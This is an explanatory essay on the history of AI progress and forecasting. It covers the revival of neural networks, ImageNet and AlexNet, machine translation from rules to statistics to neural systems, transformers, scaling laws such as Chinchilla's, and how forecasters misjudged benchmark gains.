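Training a multilayer network is not guaranteed to succeed, because it can settle on weights that no small change would improve even though better ones exist. Minsky and Papert had thought that a powerful convergence theorem might rescue multilayer networks. Researchers revived these networks without such a theorem because the results were often good enough in practice.

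The revival was large. Pennisi reported at the time, in *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, that courses were turning away interested graduate students and industry was putting millions of dollars into the research. But on most vision problems, the networks of the 1990s did not beat simpler methods by enough to justify the extra effort.

### Why other methods looked better around 2000

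One difficulty arises in step 3. The slope of the smooth unit is never more than 0.25, so unless the weights are large, each extra layer cuts the error signal to a quarter or less. After five layers, less than a thousandth of it may be left, and the early layers hardly learn.

A support vector machine avoids this. It is a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest gap between two classes of examples, and its training problem has a single best solution that a computer can reliably find. It gets curved boundaries by adding combinations of the inputs as further inputs. For example, with x₁x₂ as an added input, a single layer of weights can compute exclusive-or as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

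For images, researchers designed the input features by hand. A popular feature called SIFT describes a small patch of an image by the directions in which its brightness changes, so that a program can match the same object at different sizes and angles. Such features supplied knowledge that programs could not learn from the small datasets of the time. Researchers commonly trained on 15 to 30 pictures per category in Caltech 101, an early standard image set, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. A network with millions of weights can memorise so few examples.

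The preference was reasonable given the data and computers of 2000, though habit probably reinforced it. According to the pattern recognition blog 37steps, engineers with good alternatives were glad to have a reason to avoid perceptrons, and people who presented work on multilayer networks faced critical questions for years.

### ImageNet, 2010 to 2015

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs, which researchers led by Fei-Fei Li began publishing in 2009. From 2010, its annual contest gave each team about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of test images for which a program's five guesses did not include the correct label. The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the 2015 figure comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

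| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | Hand-designed features, support vector machine |
| 2011 | XRCE (Xerox) | 25.8% | Hand-designed features, support vector machines |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% | Deep neural network |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Average of several deep networks |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% | Deeper and wider network |
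| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | Much deeper network |

For comparison, the better of two people who tried the task had a 5.1% error rate, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*.

AlexNet was the work of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so that it need not learn to recognise an edge separately in each corner. That design was old. Hooker dates deep convolutional networks to 1982 and their combination with backpropagation to 1989. The team changed several other things together:

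- **Depth.** *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)* describes five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, with 60 million parameters in all.
- **Hardware.** The team trained it on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games that do many simple calculations at once. Training took five to six days.
- **Data.** It learned directly from the colour values of the 1.2 million images, without any hand-designed features.
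- **Training methods.** Its units output zero for negative totals and the total itself for positive ones. The slope for positive totals is 1 instead of at most 0.25, so the error signal survives more layers. A technique called dropout switched off random units during training, which made it harder for the network to memorise examples.

The second-placed team in 2012 had a 26.2% error rate with hand-designed features, slightly higher than the previous year's winner. The old approach might have reached a plateau, although the organisers had changed some of the categories. But the evidence of a plateau appeared in the same results as the replacement, so it gave no warning. At least on this benchmark, that contradicts Genewein and colleagues' expectation that a stall will come before a paradigm shift.

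Once the results were out, researchers with no stake in neural networks could master the new approach faster than most forecasters could have revised their forecasts. The vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, as did almost all in 2014. Oxford's VGG group came third in 2012 with hand-designed features and an error rate of 27.0%, then second in 2014 with a network of up to 19 layers and an error rate of 7.3%.

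### Whether AlexNet was a discontinuity

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, part of a wider study of sudden jumps in technology, measures how many years AlexNet was ahead of the earlier trend, which it takes to be a straight line through the best results of 2010 and 2011. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012. At the earlier rate, the second drop would have taken 3.9 years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend.

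Because halving a small error is harder than cutting a point from a large one, AI Impacts repeated the calculation with the logarithm and then the reciprocal of the error. By these measures, AlexNet was four and six years ahead, respectively. All three figures are below the ten years AI Impacts requires for a large discontinuity.

The result is fragile because the earlier trend consists of a single interval, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". The organisers also replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, which could have made that year's improvement look larger or smaller than it was. If earlier progress had really been half as fast, AlexNet would have been more than 12 years ahead by the reciprocal measure, and AI Impacts would have counted it as a large discontinuity.

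The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell by 9% from 2010 to 2011, by 36% in 2012 with AlexNet, and by 29%, 43% and 47% in the next three years. AlexNet's improvement was therefore large compared with the old method's but typical of the new one's. A forecaster who extended the earlier rate of improvement from 2011 would have predicted an error rate of about 18% for 2015, five times the actual figure. Most of that mistake comes from missing the lasting change in the rate of improvement, which the size of the 2012 drop alone does not show.

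### What was visible before 2012

Evidence for neural networks had been building outside ImageNet. By 2009, Hinton's students were getting better results in speech recognition with deep networks. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft reported that a deep network had cut the share of misrecognised words in a standard test of telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. That was a large improvement on a hard, commercially important problem that many groups had worked on for years.

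Networks trained on GPUs were also winning smaller image contests. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues at the Swiss institute IDSIA reached an error of 0.35% on handwritten digits with an ordinary multilayer network, trained by plain backpropagation on a GPU. The following year, IDSIA won a German traffic-sign recognition contest with 99.46% accuracy, compared with 98.84% for people. Hooker lists a jump on ImageNet in 2011 and credits it to Cireşan, but Russakovsky and colleagues list four teams for that year's contest, none of them from IDSIA. A sceptic could still say that digits and traffic signs were much easier than ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object.

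Meanwhile, computing was getting steadily cheaper. Hooker estimates that microprocessor performance improved about a thousandfold from 1980 to 2010. AlexNet took six days to train on two GPUs, and would have taken about 16 years on hardware a thousand times slower.

Relatively few people acted on these signals. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research had funded Hinton and a small network of like-minded researchers since 2004, when the subject was unfashionable. Microsoft brought in Hinton and his students to work on speech, IBM and Google soon followed with their own speech systems, and Google set up a deep learning team in 2011. But in the 2012 ImageNet contest, only one of the six teams, from Toronto, entered a deep network. Google bought the three Toronto researchers' company a few months later.

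By late 2011, a well-informed observer could have given neural networks a good chance of taking over image recognition within a few years. The case would have been far weaker five years earlier. The enthusiasm of the late 1980s was still a reason for caution, because it had rested on the same basic method.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. The main example is neural networks, which depend on multiplying large matrices. Ordinary processors did this slowly because they had to move data through a narrow channel to memory. Specialised machines of the 1980s, including those of Japan's Fifth Generation project, mostly suited logic programming. Neural networks got suitable hardware only because video games had created a mass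 market for GPUs. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

The theory fits the period from 1986 to 2012 well, but not the decline of the 1960s. Rosenblatt's generation lacked a way to train several layers, and a faster computer would not have provided one. Hardware alone was not enough in 2012 either. Without ImageNet's labelled photographs, a network with 60 million parameters would have had too little to learn from. The new units and dropout also mattered. Competitors could use the same chips, and the University of Amsterdam team that won ImageNet's object localisation task in 2011 had trained its support vector machine on a GPU.

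It is also doubtful whether "lottery" is the right word. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the perceptron controversy* argues that neural networks 20 years earlier would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. If so, they lost mainly because they were too expensive, and falling costs would have made them competitive sooner or later. GPUs then affected when neural networks succeeded more than whether they did. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

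*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) objects that researchers can influence hardware as well as be influenced by it, and advises them to develop algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available. Neural network researchers tried to get their own chips in the 1990s, but the projects were short-lived. Hooker attributes this to the high cost of each new version and the lack of a consumer market to pay for it. Once deep learning made money, companies designed chips around it. Researchers seem to gain influence over hardware mostly after their approach has succeeded, which makes it harder for another approach to replace it.

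This case suggests that forecasters look for neglected methods that improve with more computing power, and estimate when that power will become affordable. Such methods are harder to find when they don't suit the chips everyone is buying. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to cope better with rotated objects, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. Capsule networks may be a poor idea, but slow training on GPUs is not good evidence of that, just as slow training on 1990 processors was not good evidence against neural networks.

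## Machine translation, from rules to statistics to neural networks

Machine translation has passed through three paradigms, and people measured translation quality from early on. The first programs used hand-written rules, as expert systems later did. From the late 1980s, a group at IBM replaced the rules with statistics drawn from translated text, and around 2016 neural networks replaced the statistical systems. Each new method was at first worse than the old one by at least one important measure, so a forecaster who ranked methods by their current quality could easily have chosen the wrong one.

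### Six rules and 250 words

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes its dictionary of 250 word stems and endings, and its six rules for choosing between translations and reordering words. For example, the stem *ugl-* means "angle" with the ending *-a* and "coal" with the ending *-ya*. The dictionary listed both meanings and gave each ending a code, which the program used to choose the meaning to print.

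Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machines might well be translating important kinds of text in "five, perhaps three, years". A newspaper reported an estimate that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, an 80-fold increase in vocabulary with only about 17 times as many rules.

The demonstration was poor evidence for either forecast, because the team had designed the rules and dictionary around the sample sentences. No dictionary entry had more than two English equivalents, the rules depended only on neighbouring words, and the sample contained no questions, negatives or compound sentences. When Georgetown received money for a full project in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

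### What ALPAC found

In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the government agencies funding machine translation research, which had spent about $20 million on it in ten years. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text, and none is in immediate prospect". It used the term to mean useful output that no human had edited.

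The committee had measurements to support this. In one study, people who read raw machine translations of Russian physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing improved the output but eliminated the savings. The US Air Force's edited machine translations cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside translators cost $33. Another government service charged $16 per 1,000 English words for translations that experts judged better. Human translators were also plentiful.

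ALPAC still wanted the government to fund computational linguistics as a science, along with practical work on producing translations faster, aids for human translators and better ways to measure quality. A letter printed with the report suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, and warned that experiments with miniature models of language had proved "seriously deceptive". Funders paid more attention to the negative finding. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had translation projects.

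The report's short-term forecast was right, but its longer-term expectations were less accurate. The committee had expected a better understanding of language to come first and help with translation later. The blog post *can be aptly compared with challenges* (2008) argues that the committee got the future "exactly wrong", because linguists still rarely used large collections of text, while statistical translation was making remarkable progress.

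Research on rule-based translation continued, with more elegant designs that separated the grammar from the program, but the gains were small. In *Current Research in Machine Translation* (Somers, 1990), a specialist in the field admits that nearly 25 years after ALPAC, results were not much better than those of first-generation systems. Most commercial products, including the market leader Systran, still used first-generation designs.

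### Translation as decoding

In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that computers could translate with statistics, but researchers soon dropped the idea on theoretical grounds. *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) argues that the real obstacles were weak computers and a lack of machine-readable text. By 1990 computers were about 100,000 times faster than in 1950, and the Canadian parliament's proceedings supplied about three million pairs of matching English and French sentences.

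The IBM group treated a French sentence as an English one that had passed through a noisy channel, which turns English into French. To translate a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e that most probably went in:

ê = argmax P(e) P(f|e)

- P(e) is the language model, the probability that somebody would write e in English. The program estimates it from English text alone, by counting short runs of words.
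- P(f|e) is the translation model, the probability that e would come out of the channel as f.
- argmax means that the program picks the e for which the product is largest.

The formula follows from Bayes' theorem, P(e|f) = P(e) P(f|e) / P(f). Since P(f) is the same for every English candidate, the program can ignore it.

Take the French phrase *un chat noir*, with invented probabilities:

| Candidate | Language model | Translation model | Product |
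|---|---|---|---|
| a cat black | 1 in a million | 0.02 | 0.02 in a million |
| a black cat | 200 in a million | 0.01 | 2 in a million |
| a black dog | 300 in a million | 0.00001 | 0.003 in a million |

"A cat black" has the right words but keeps the French order, and "a black dog" is good English with the wrong meaning. "A black cat" is the best translation because it does well enough on both meaning and fluency.

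The program had no information about which words correspond, so it started by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. It then calculated the probability of each way of matching the words in a sentence pair, counted the matches in proportion to those probabilities, used the counts to make new estimates, and repeated the process. If *maison* keeps appearing opposite "house", that match becomes more probable and other matches for *maison* become less so. From 40,000 sentence pairs, the program learned that "the" usually becomes *le* or *la*. It also gave *bravo* a 99% probability as the translation of "hear", because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French speakers shout "Bravo!"

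In a test on 73 new sentences with a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, Brown and colleagues judged 48% of the translations reasonable. Only 5% matched the official version exactly. But the translation model had used about 1% of the available data, so using more was an obvious way to improve it.

### Resistance and a ceiling

Many experts disliked the approach. In 1988 an anonymous conference reviewer rejected the IBM group's work with the remark "crude force of computers is not science", according to a 2010 blog post of that title, which quotes a speech by IBM's Fred Jelinek. On a panel that year about the next 20 years of machine translation, Somers forecast better dictionaries and friendlier software. Peter Brown of IBM presented the statistical method on the same panel, and Somers joined the attack on it, asking where the linguistics was. Two years later Somers conceded that IBM had been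 testing assumptions the field had accepted since 1966, and that its early results had not been significantly worse than those of orthodox systems.

*The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown et al., 1994) reports how IBM's system compared with Systran in tests run for ARPA. The tests rated translations from 0 to 1 on fluency (how well-formed the English is) and adequacy (how much of the meaning survives).

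| System | Fluency, 1992 | Fluency, 1993 | Adequacy, 1992 | Adequacy, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systran (rules) | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |
| Candide (statistics) | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |

Candide was ahead on fluency in both years but behind on adequacy. The adequacy gap shrank from 0.111 to 0.073, and at that rate it would have closed in about two more years. The narrowing was worth noticing, though two annual tests are very weak evidence for a trend.

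Wilks (1993), in *Developments in MT Research in the US*, expected purely statistical translation to stop improving, for three reasons. IBM's language model looked at only three words at a time, although words far apart in a sentence can depend on each other. Few languages had as much translated text as the Canadian parliamentary proceedings provided for English and French. The purely statistical system had stalled at about 40% acceptable sentences, after which IBM added grammatical information such as the base forms of verbs. Wilks concluded that future systems would probably combine statistics with symbolic knowledge. The three-word window was a real limit, but neural networks eventually removed it without hand-written grammar.

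### BLEU and phrase-based translation

IBM's first model could not treat a group of English words as a unit. To translate "to go" as *aller*, it had to learn that "go" produces *aller* and "to" produces nothing. Phrase-based systems, which became the standard in the 2000s, store translations for whole sequences of words and search for the highest-scoring combination. Google's public translation service used Systran for most languages until 2007, when Google finished replacing it with its own statistical system.

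By then researchers had a cheap measure of progress. BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published in 2002, compares a program's output with human reference translations. It counts what share of the output's single words also appear in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the four shares, and B is a penalty for output shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "the court rejected the final appeal" and the program writes "the court rejected the last appeal". The shares are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, and there is no penalty. The score is 0.54, usually written as 54, even though the translation is correct. Because the score means little by itself, researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set and use it to compare systems.

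*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) notes that each doubling of the training text had given statistical systems a fixed gain in BLEU. Each equal gain therefore took twice as much text as the last, though these were not diminishing returns by Gwern's definition. Progress over time had also slowed. On one fixed English-to-German test, the University of Edinburgh's phrase-based system gained only about one point between 2013 and 2016.

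### Neural translation, 2014 to 2016

Researchers had tried since the early 1990s to train a neural network to do the entire job of translation, with limited success. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, and two colleagues at Google published a method called sequence-to-sequence learning. One network, the encoder, converts the source sentence into a list of numbers. A second, the decoder, produces the translation one word at a time, based on the source and the words it has already produced.

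Early versions squeezed the whole sentence into one list of fixed length, so they did badly on long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio solved much of this problem with attention. The encoder now keeps a separate list for each source word. Before each output word, a small network scores how relevant every source word is, and the program converts the scores s into weights that add up to 1:

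weight of word t = e^(s_t) / (sum of e^s over all source words)

If three source words have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the decoder draws mostly on the first word. The transformer, which began as a translation model in 2017, is built around attention.

Early neural systems could score well below phrase-based ones. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) compares results on a standard English-to-German test. A phrase-based system scored 20.7 BLEU, while an early single network with attention scored 16.5. By 2016 a deeper network had reached 20.6, and Google's system scored 24.6. On English to French, where much more training text was available, a combination of several networks had already beaten the best phrase-based system by half a point in late 2014.

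The results of WMT, an annual contest in which research groups translate the same news stories, show how quickly the field changed. In 2015 a neural entry from Montreal was among the strongest for English to German. In 2016 neural systems from Edinburgh won for English to German and several other language pairs.

Google began to switch its public service to neural translation in September 2016, starting with Chinese to English. It had said that the new system cut translation errors by 60%, but this figure came from quality ratings, not a count of errors. Human raters scored translations of 500 sentences per language pair from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). From Chinese to English, the phrase-based system averaged 3.69, the neural system 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the neural system closed 60% of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators. Across six language pairs,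 the share ranged from 58% to 87%. The sentences were fairly simple and taken out of context, but the improvement was large for a single change of method.

The same study gives a reason not to rely on BLEU alone. When Wu and colleagues used RL to train their English-to-French system for BLEU, its score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. They left RL out of the production system.

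### The crossover

An experiment by Koehn and Knowles helps explain why neural translation looked weak for so long. They took 385.7 million words of English text with Spanish translations and halved it repeatedly to make ten smaller training sets, the smallest 1/1,024 of the whole. They trained a neural system and a phrase-based system on each set and scored both on news stories.

| English words in training set | Neural BLEU | Phrase-based BLEU |
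|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 |

When trained on the smallest set, the neural system produced useless translations. It turned a headline about a Republican strategy to counter Obama's re-election into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body and self-determination. Its translations became respectable at about 6 million words of training data, and it overtook the phrase-based system at about 15 million. Adding a language model trained on a large amount of Spanish text raised the best phrase-based score to 30.4, still below the best neural score.

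Over the whole range, the neural system gained about 3.0 points per doubling of the data and the phrase-based system 1.2. Someone who looked only at the results for small training sets would have dismissed the neural method, even though the slopes showed it was catching up. A forecaster should therefore compare how fast two methods improve with more resources, as well as how good they are now.

Comparing slopes correctly showed which method would win, but slopes can also mislead about the size of the lead. The neural system gained 4.0 points per doubling of the training data up to 24.1 million words, but only 1.35 per doubling after that, against 0.9 for its rival. Extending the early slope would have given a final score of about 42, when the actual score was 31.

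The threshold also depended on how researchers tuned the neural systems. In 2019 Rico Sennrich and Biao Zhang showed that neural systems tuned for small training sets could beat phrase-based ones with far less data. Even after the neural system in the 2017 experiments had overtaken the phrase-based one overall, it did worse on sentences of more than about 60 word pieces. And when Koehn and Knowles trained German-to-English systems on medical text and tested them on law, the neural one scored 3.9 and the phrase-based one 10.2. Companies with plenty of suitable text had little reason to wait until neural systems were better in every case. Google's training sets were 100 to 1,000 times larger than those in the public contests, far beyond the crossover.

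### How long each replacement took

Weaver was right about statistics four decades early, and the IBM group backed the idea when most specialists were hostile to it. Even after Candide's results, Knoblock (1996) described researchers as split between knowledge-based, statistical and hybrid methods. Google completed its switch about 14 years after Candide's first competitive scores.

Neural networks took over much faster. Google switched to them about two years after a neural system first beat a strong phrase-based one. By 2013, AlexNet and the results in speech recognition had given outsiders reason to expect neural networks to spread to translation, although the failures of the 1990s gave them reason to doubt it.

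Much of the difference probably came from the resources that already existed. In 1993 the web had barely begun, and large collections of translated text existed for only a few languages. By 2014 researchers had the text, GPUs, shared tests and an agreed scoring method, all of which they could immediately use for neural systems. Google also had a translation service with hundreds of millions of users, where it could deploy a better model as soon as it had one that ran fast enough.

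## Transformers and the discovery of scaling laws, 2017 to 2022

The neural translation systems of 2016 were hard to enlarge because they processed text one word at a time. In 2017 a group at Google removed this obstacle with the transformer, and over the next five years researchers measured how a transformer's error, or loss, falls as model size, data and compute increase. These scaling laws let them predict a large model's loss before training it. Professional forecasters in the same period still predicted test scores that were far too low.

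### Why recurrent networks were hard to scale

A recurrent network processes a text in order and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each word, it combines the previous state with the new word to compute the next state. The most common version was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which has adjustable gates that control how much of the old state each update keeps.

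This order of computation limits the speed of training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a program can convert all the words of a text into numbers at once, but must compute each state from the one before it. A text of 1,000 words therefore takes 1,000 steps in sequence, which a GPU cannot run in parallel. Developers could process many texts at the same time, but memory soon ran out when the texts were long.

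The chain also makes it hard to connect distant words. Information from the first word of a 50-word sentence reaches the last state only after 49 updates, and during training the error signal has to pass back through the same updates. The attention mechanism in translation systems gave the decoder a direct link to every source word, but the encoder and decoder were both still recurrent.

### How self-attention works

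Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped recurrence and let the words of a text attend to one another, which is called self-attention. One layer works as follows:

1. The network multiplies each word's list of numbers by three learned matrices to get three new lists: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what the word needs from other words, the key describes what it has to offer, and the value is the information it passes on.
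2. To score how relevant one word is to another, the network multiplies the query of the one by the key of the other, number by number, and adds up the results. It divides each score by the square root of the length of the lists, because very large scores would leave almost no error signal for training.
3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, with the same exponential formula as in neural translation.
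4. The word's new list is the average of all the values, using these weights.

In the sentence "the contract lapsed because nobody renewed it", the query for "it" might closely match the key for "contract". The new list for "it" would then contain a lot of information about the contract.

Within a layer, the computation for one word doesn't depend on the result for another, so a GPU can process the whole text with a few large matrix multiplications. The layers still run one after another, but the original transformer had only six in its encoder and six in its decoder, however long the text. Self-attention connects any two words in one step. It doesn't account for word order, so the network adds a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position.

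A transformer that predicts text also needs a mask, which stops each word from attending to later ones. During training, the model can then predict every word of a 1,000-word text in a single pass, using only the words before each one. When it writes new text, it still has to produce the words one by one.

The disadvantage is that the network compares every pair of words. For n words, each represented by a list of d numbers, a self-attention layer takes on the order of n²d operations and a recurrent layer nd², so the ratio of self-attention to recurrent operations is n/d. If d is 512, self-attention takes about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer on a 50-word sentence but about ten times as many on a 5,000-word document.

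On the standard English-to-German translation test, the larger transformer scored 28.4 BLEU, while a single network from Google's 2016 system had scored 24.6 with about the same training compute. A smaller transformer, trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs, scored 27.3 with a seventh of the compute. From English to French, the smaller transformer scored 38.1, below the older network's 39.9, but used about a fortieth of the compute.

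### Power laws before transformers

Later in 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu showed in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that the error of neural networks falls predictably as their training data grow. They used about 50 years of GPU time to train networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each domain the error followed a power law, so every doubling of the data cut it by about the same percentage. The exponents mostly lay between 0.07 and 0.35, although theory had suggested 0.5 or 1. For models that predict words, the exponent was 0.0656, so doubling the data cut the loss by about 4%, and halving the loss would have taken almost 40,000 times as much data.

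The architecture seemed to affect only the constant in front of the power law. LSTMs and recurrent highway networks had almost exactly the same exponent despite their different internal structures. Hestness and colleagues, who did not test a transformer, concluded that researchers could compare architectures on small datasets, because the better one should keep its proportional lead as the data grow.

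Some of the largest language models in the study did worse than the power law predicted. The researchers took this as a sign of poor training settings, and increasing the batch size and learning rate usually closed much of the gap. Someone who had seen only the initial results could have mistaken poor tuning for diminishing returns.

### Bigger models or more data

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues reported similar laws for transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They found exponents of 0.05 for compute, 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data. The shape of the network hardly mattered, since changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

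They also trained LSTMs on the same text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers of the same size did, but fell behind on later ones, as one would expect if the hidden state gradually loses older information. An experiment with short passages could therefore have missed much of the transformer's advantage.

Their advice on how to use more compute influenced developers most. They found that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger but use less than twice as much data. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to the development of large models such as GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and a later model, Megatron-Turing NLG, had 530 billion, but developers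 trained both on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws would eventually contradict each other, because if the data grow this slowly, the law for compute will predict a lower loss than the law for data allows. They estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that transformer language models might reach their maximum performance there.

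This forecast of a plateau was far too early. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations. If GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute, as Forethought's figures suggest, it used about 25 times the compute at the supposed limit, and its loss still matched the prediction of OpenAI's scaling law. The contradiction arose from the recommended slow growth in training data, and that part of the advice turned out to be wrong.

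Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers at DeepMind to find the best balance between model size and training data for a given amount of compute. In one of their three methods, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets. Models that were too small lacked capacity, and models that were too large used up the budget before processing enough text, so the best size lay in between. The best model size and amount of data both grew roughly with the square root of compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should increase each about 3.2-fold.

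Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the earlier error partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for every model and measured losses partway through, before the learning rate had fully dropped, so short training runs looked worse than they were. Differences in how each team counted compute also contributed.

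Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Operations, at six per parameter per token | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
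| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Their formula for the loss, with N parameters and D tokens, shows where the gain came from:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The last two terms are the errors due to limited model size and limited data. For Gopher they are 0.05 and 0.25, so most of the error that more resources could remove came from a lack of data. For Chinchilla they are 0.08 and 0.16, and its total loss is 1.94, compared with 1.99 for Gopher. The constants are less certain than these figures suggest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes their confidence intervals, one of which ran only from 0.454 to 0.455. But the comparison between the two models doesn't depend on them, and Chinchilla also took less compute to run.

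This improvement did not require a new architecture. For two years, developers had followed a scaling law that was precise but described an inefficient way to use their compute. A scaling law predicts the performance of a given training recipe, so a better recipe can exceed its predictions.

### What forecasters expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, launched a contest for professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind. They predicted the best score any AI system would have on each of four tests at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. The first results came in a year later.

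| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with images altered to mislead the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Gopher had beaten their MMLU forecast for 2022, and Chinchilla also beat their 2023 forecast of 63.4%. On MATH, a Google model reached 50.3% on the day the question closed, nearly the 52% that the forecasters had expected in 2025. By early 2025, the best models scored about 97% on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

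Weak incentives and the platform's limit on how much uncertainty people could express may explain part of the error. The prize money came to about $20 per participant for each question. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast, without that limit, from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. The group gave about a 75% chance of a MATH score below 50.3% in 2026. Machine learning researchers probably would not have done better. Steinhardt had been surprised by how high the contest's forecast for 2025 was, and thought most colleagues expected even slower progress.

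The forecasters also had very little data to extrapolate from. MATH was new, the best score was 6.9%, and researchers had tried only a few models on it. The Google model wrote out its reasoning step by step, and its developers took the most common answer from many attempts. Researchers had used neither technique in the early tests on MATH.

Scaling laws would not have given forecasters the answer either, because the laws predict loss, not test scores. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model must get every one right. A model that gets each step right 77% of the time solves about 7% of such problems, while one that does so 93% of the time solves about 48%. A moderate improvement in each step can therefore produce a large jump in the score. There was also a precedent in LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year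 of the test's release. A forecaster who had looked at other new tests would have given a large jump a higher probability.

Some forecasters did better the following year. In *ai forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt reports that his own predictions for June 2023 were slightly too high for MATH and too low for MMLU, but within the range he had expected. The forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did notably worse on MMLU, even though they had an extra month of information and could read Steinhardt's published predictions.

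### Where the efficiency gains came from

Chinchilla got more out of the same compute, as the transformer had in 2017. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that all such improvements together had made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which changes were responsible.

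The researchers first removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. A better way of keeping the signals inside the network at a steady size reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, a better training algorithm by 1.67, and a newer way of marking positions by 1.44. Multiplying all the estimates, including one for the move from LSTMs, gave 21.7. The complete modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at that scale, so the improvements partly overlap, and nearly all of the factor of 22,000 remained unexplained.

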